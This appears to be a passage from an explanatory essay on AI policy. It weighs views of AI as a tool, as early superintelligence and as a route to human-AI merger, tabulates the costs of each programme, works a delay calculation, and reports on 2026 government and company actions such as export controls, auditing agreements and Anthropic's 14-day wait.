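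Some people also expect early superintelligence but want to win the race to build it. Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who would have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Amodei's proposals keep part of this strategy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to deny China advanced chips so that America keeps its lead during a slowdown.

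Racing makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds, since a misaligned superintelligence would be as dangerous to its makers as to their rivals. A country that expected to lose permanently would also have a reason to sabotage the leader's data centres.

### Building, enhancing and sharing

Kurzweil would keep building AI. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He thought this threshold was too vague and warned that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. In his view, delay would also mean that some people die who could otherwise have lived long enough to merge with AI. But he accepts narrow limits. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he opposed nanorobots that could copy themselves in the natural environment, while urging regulators to approve medical technology faster.

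A merger would also require trials of brain implants in healthy people, so regulators would have to decide how much surgical risk a volunteer may accept for an unproven benefit.

Access to enhancement would matter more than access to most new technologies. If enhanced people could earn more and spend the money on further enhancement, a small early advantage might keep growing. Kurzweil expects prices to fall quickly, as they did for mobile phones. That is plausible for software but less so for surgery, so governments might have to pay for the operations.

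People whose work disappeared would need an income in the meantime. Kurzweil predicted in 2018 that rich countries would have a universal basic income by the early 2030s. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026) lists Amodei's more gradual proposals, which include tax credits for firms that keep their staff, long-term income support, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. All of these could help people displaced by AI even if nobody ever merged with it.

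### What each mistake would cost

The table shows the main loss if governments followed one programme and a particular view turned out to be true.

| Programme | Tool view true | Superintelligence view true | Merger view true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build resilience and leave developers mostly free | Harms such as inequality, if ordinary policy is too slow | Control of AI, and possibly human survival | Years of progress on enhancement |
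| Slow down or ban superintelligence | Useful AI, and liberties restricted for no reason | Some benefits of AI, or everything if a rival breaks the deal | Lives that faster progress would have saved |
| Keep building and invest in enhancement | Money and health spent on implants that add little | Control of AI, because machines outrun people before they can merge | Equality, if few can afford it, and perhaps the identity of those who merge |

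Some of these losses would be easier to reverse than others. A government can stop funding defences or implants that prove unnecessary. It can also end a slowdown, though its companies might not catch up with a foreign rival that had carried on. It is harder to predict whether a government would give up new powers. The United States eventually rolled back its restrictions on encryption, but Narayanan and Kapoor also note that terrorism with dynamite led to wider FBI surveillance. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Extinction would be final, but so would deaths caused by a delay, so slowing down is not automatically the cautious choice.

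A rough calculation shows why people weigh these losses so differently. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone, *q* the share of that danger a delay would remove, *N* the number of people alive and *d* the number who would die because of the delay. If only lives today count, the delay is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *N* > *d*.

Suppose a one-year delay would halve the danger but postpone medical advances that could prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Then *d* is 6 million. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a 20% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the delay would save 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 800 million lives on average. The sceptics' 0.12% gives 4.8 million, slightly fewer than the 6 million lives lost through the delay. If halving the danger took ten years and 60 million people died as a result,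 the concerned group should still accept the delay, but the sceptics should clearly refuse.

The medical figures are invented, but the difference between the two groups is real and large enough that it would remain even if the figures changed considerably. Someone who also counts future generations might accept a long delay even at odds of 0.12%, while someone with a fatal illness might refuse a short delay at much higher odds because she would be harmed by it herself.

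Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the inputs. They did not attach probabilities to their own forecasts, and they think drastic restrictions could make matters worse. If a country relied on restrictions and neglected its defences, a cheaper way to train models could suddenly expose it to danger. In that case *q* might be small or even negative.

### Measures that more than one view supports

In a joint 2025 article, Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team looked for policies they could all accept. They agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that current AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They supported transparency, auditing and reporting, and wanted governments to build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that a secret intelligence explosion would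 be bad and that governments should watch for one.

These measures help under either forecast because they mostly produce information. If AI is a normal technology, audits reveal ordinary faults and show regulators where rules are unnecessary. If AI research starts to speed up uncontrollably, audits may provide the first warning. Narayanan and Kapoor include legal protection for independent safety researchers among the measures both sides can support, but they complained in May 2026 that the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them.

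The camps also agree about resilience more than their arguments suggest. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Anthropic's proposal combines rules for developers with investment in society's ability to withstand biological attacks and cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want that investment, but they would be more wary of the rules for developers, which would let a government agency block or withdraw a model.

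Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust one another would already have a way to check compliance if they signed an agreement. Little would be lost if they never signed one. It also recommends extending America's lead over China, which is low-regret only for people who trust the United States to use that lead safely. *Radical Optionality* argues more generally for building government capacity now, because governments cannot create it quickly and will need it if AI transforms the world within ten years.

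### What governments and companies did in 2026

The US government had already restricted individual models by the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls led to a several-week suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September proposal. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States and China still agreed on a hotline for AI incidents later that month. Trump and six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal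 controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

Companies kept releasing stronger models. Zvi lists new ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in November alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its 14-day wait at the end of that month and may lengthen it. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and held back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved.

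Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Its share prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so some delay probably did happen. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates and check the exemptions, but Zvi reports that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.
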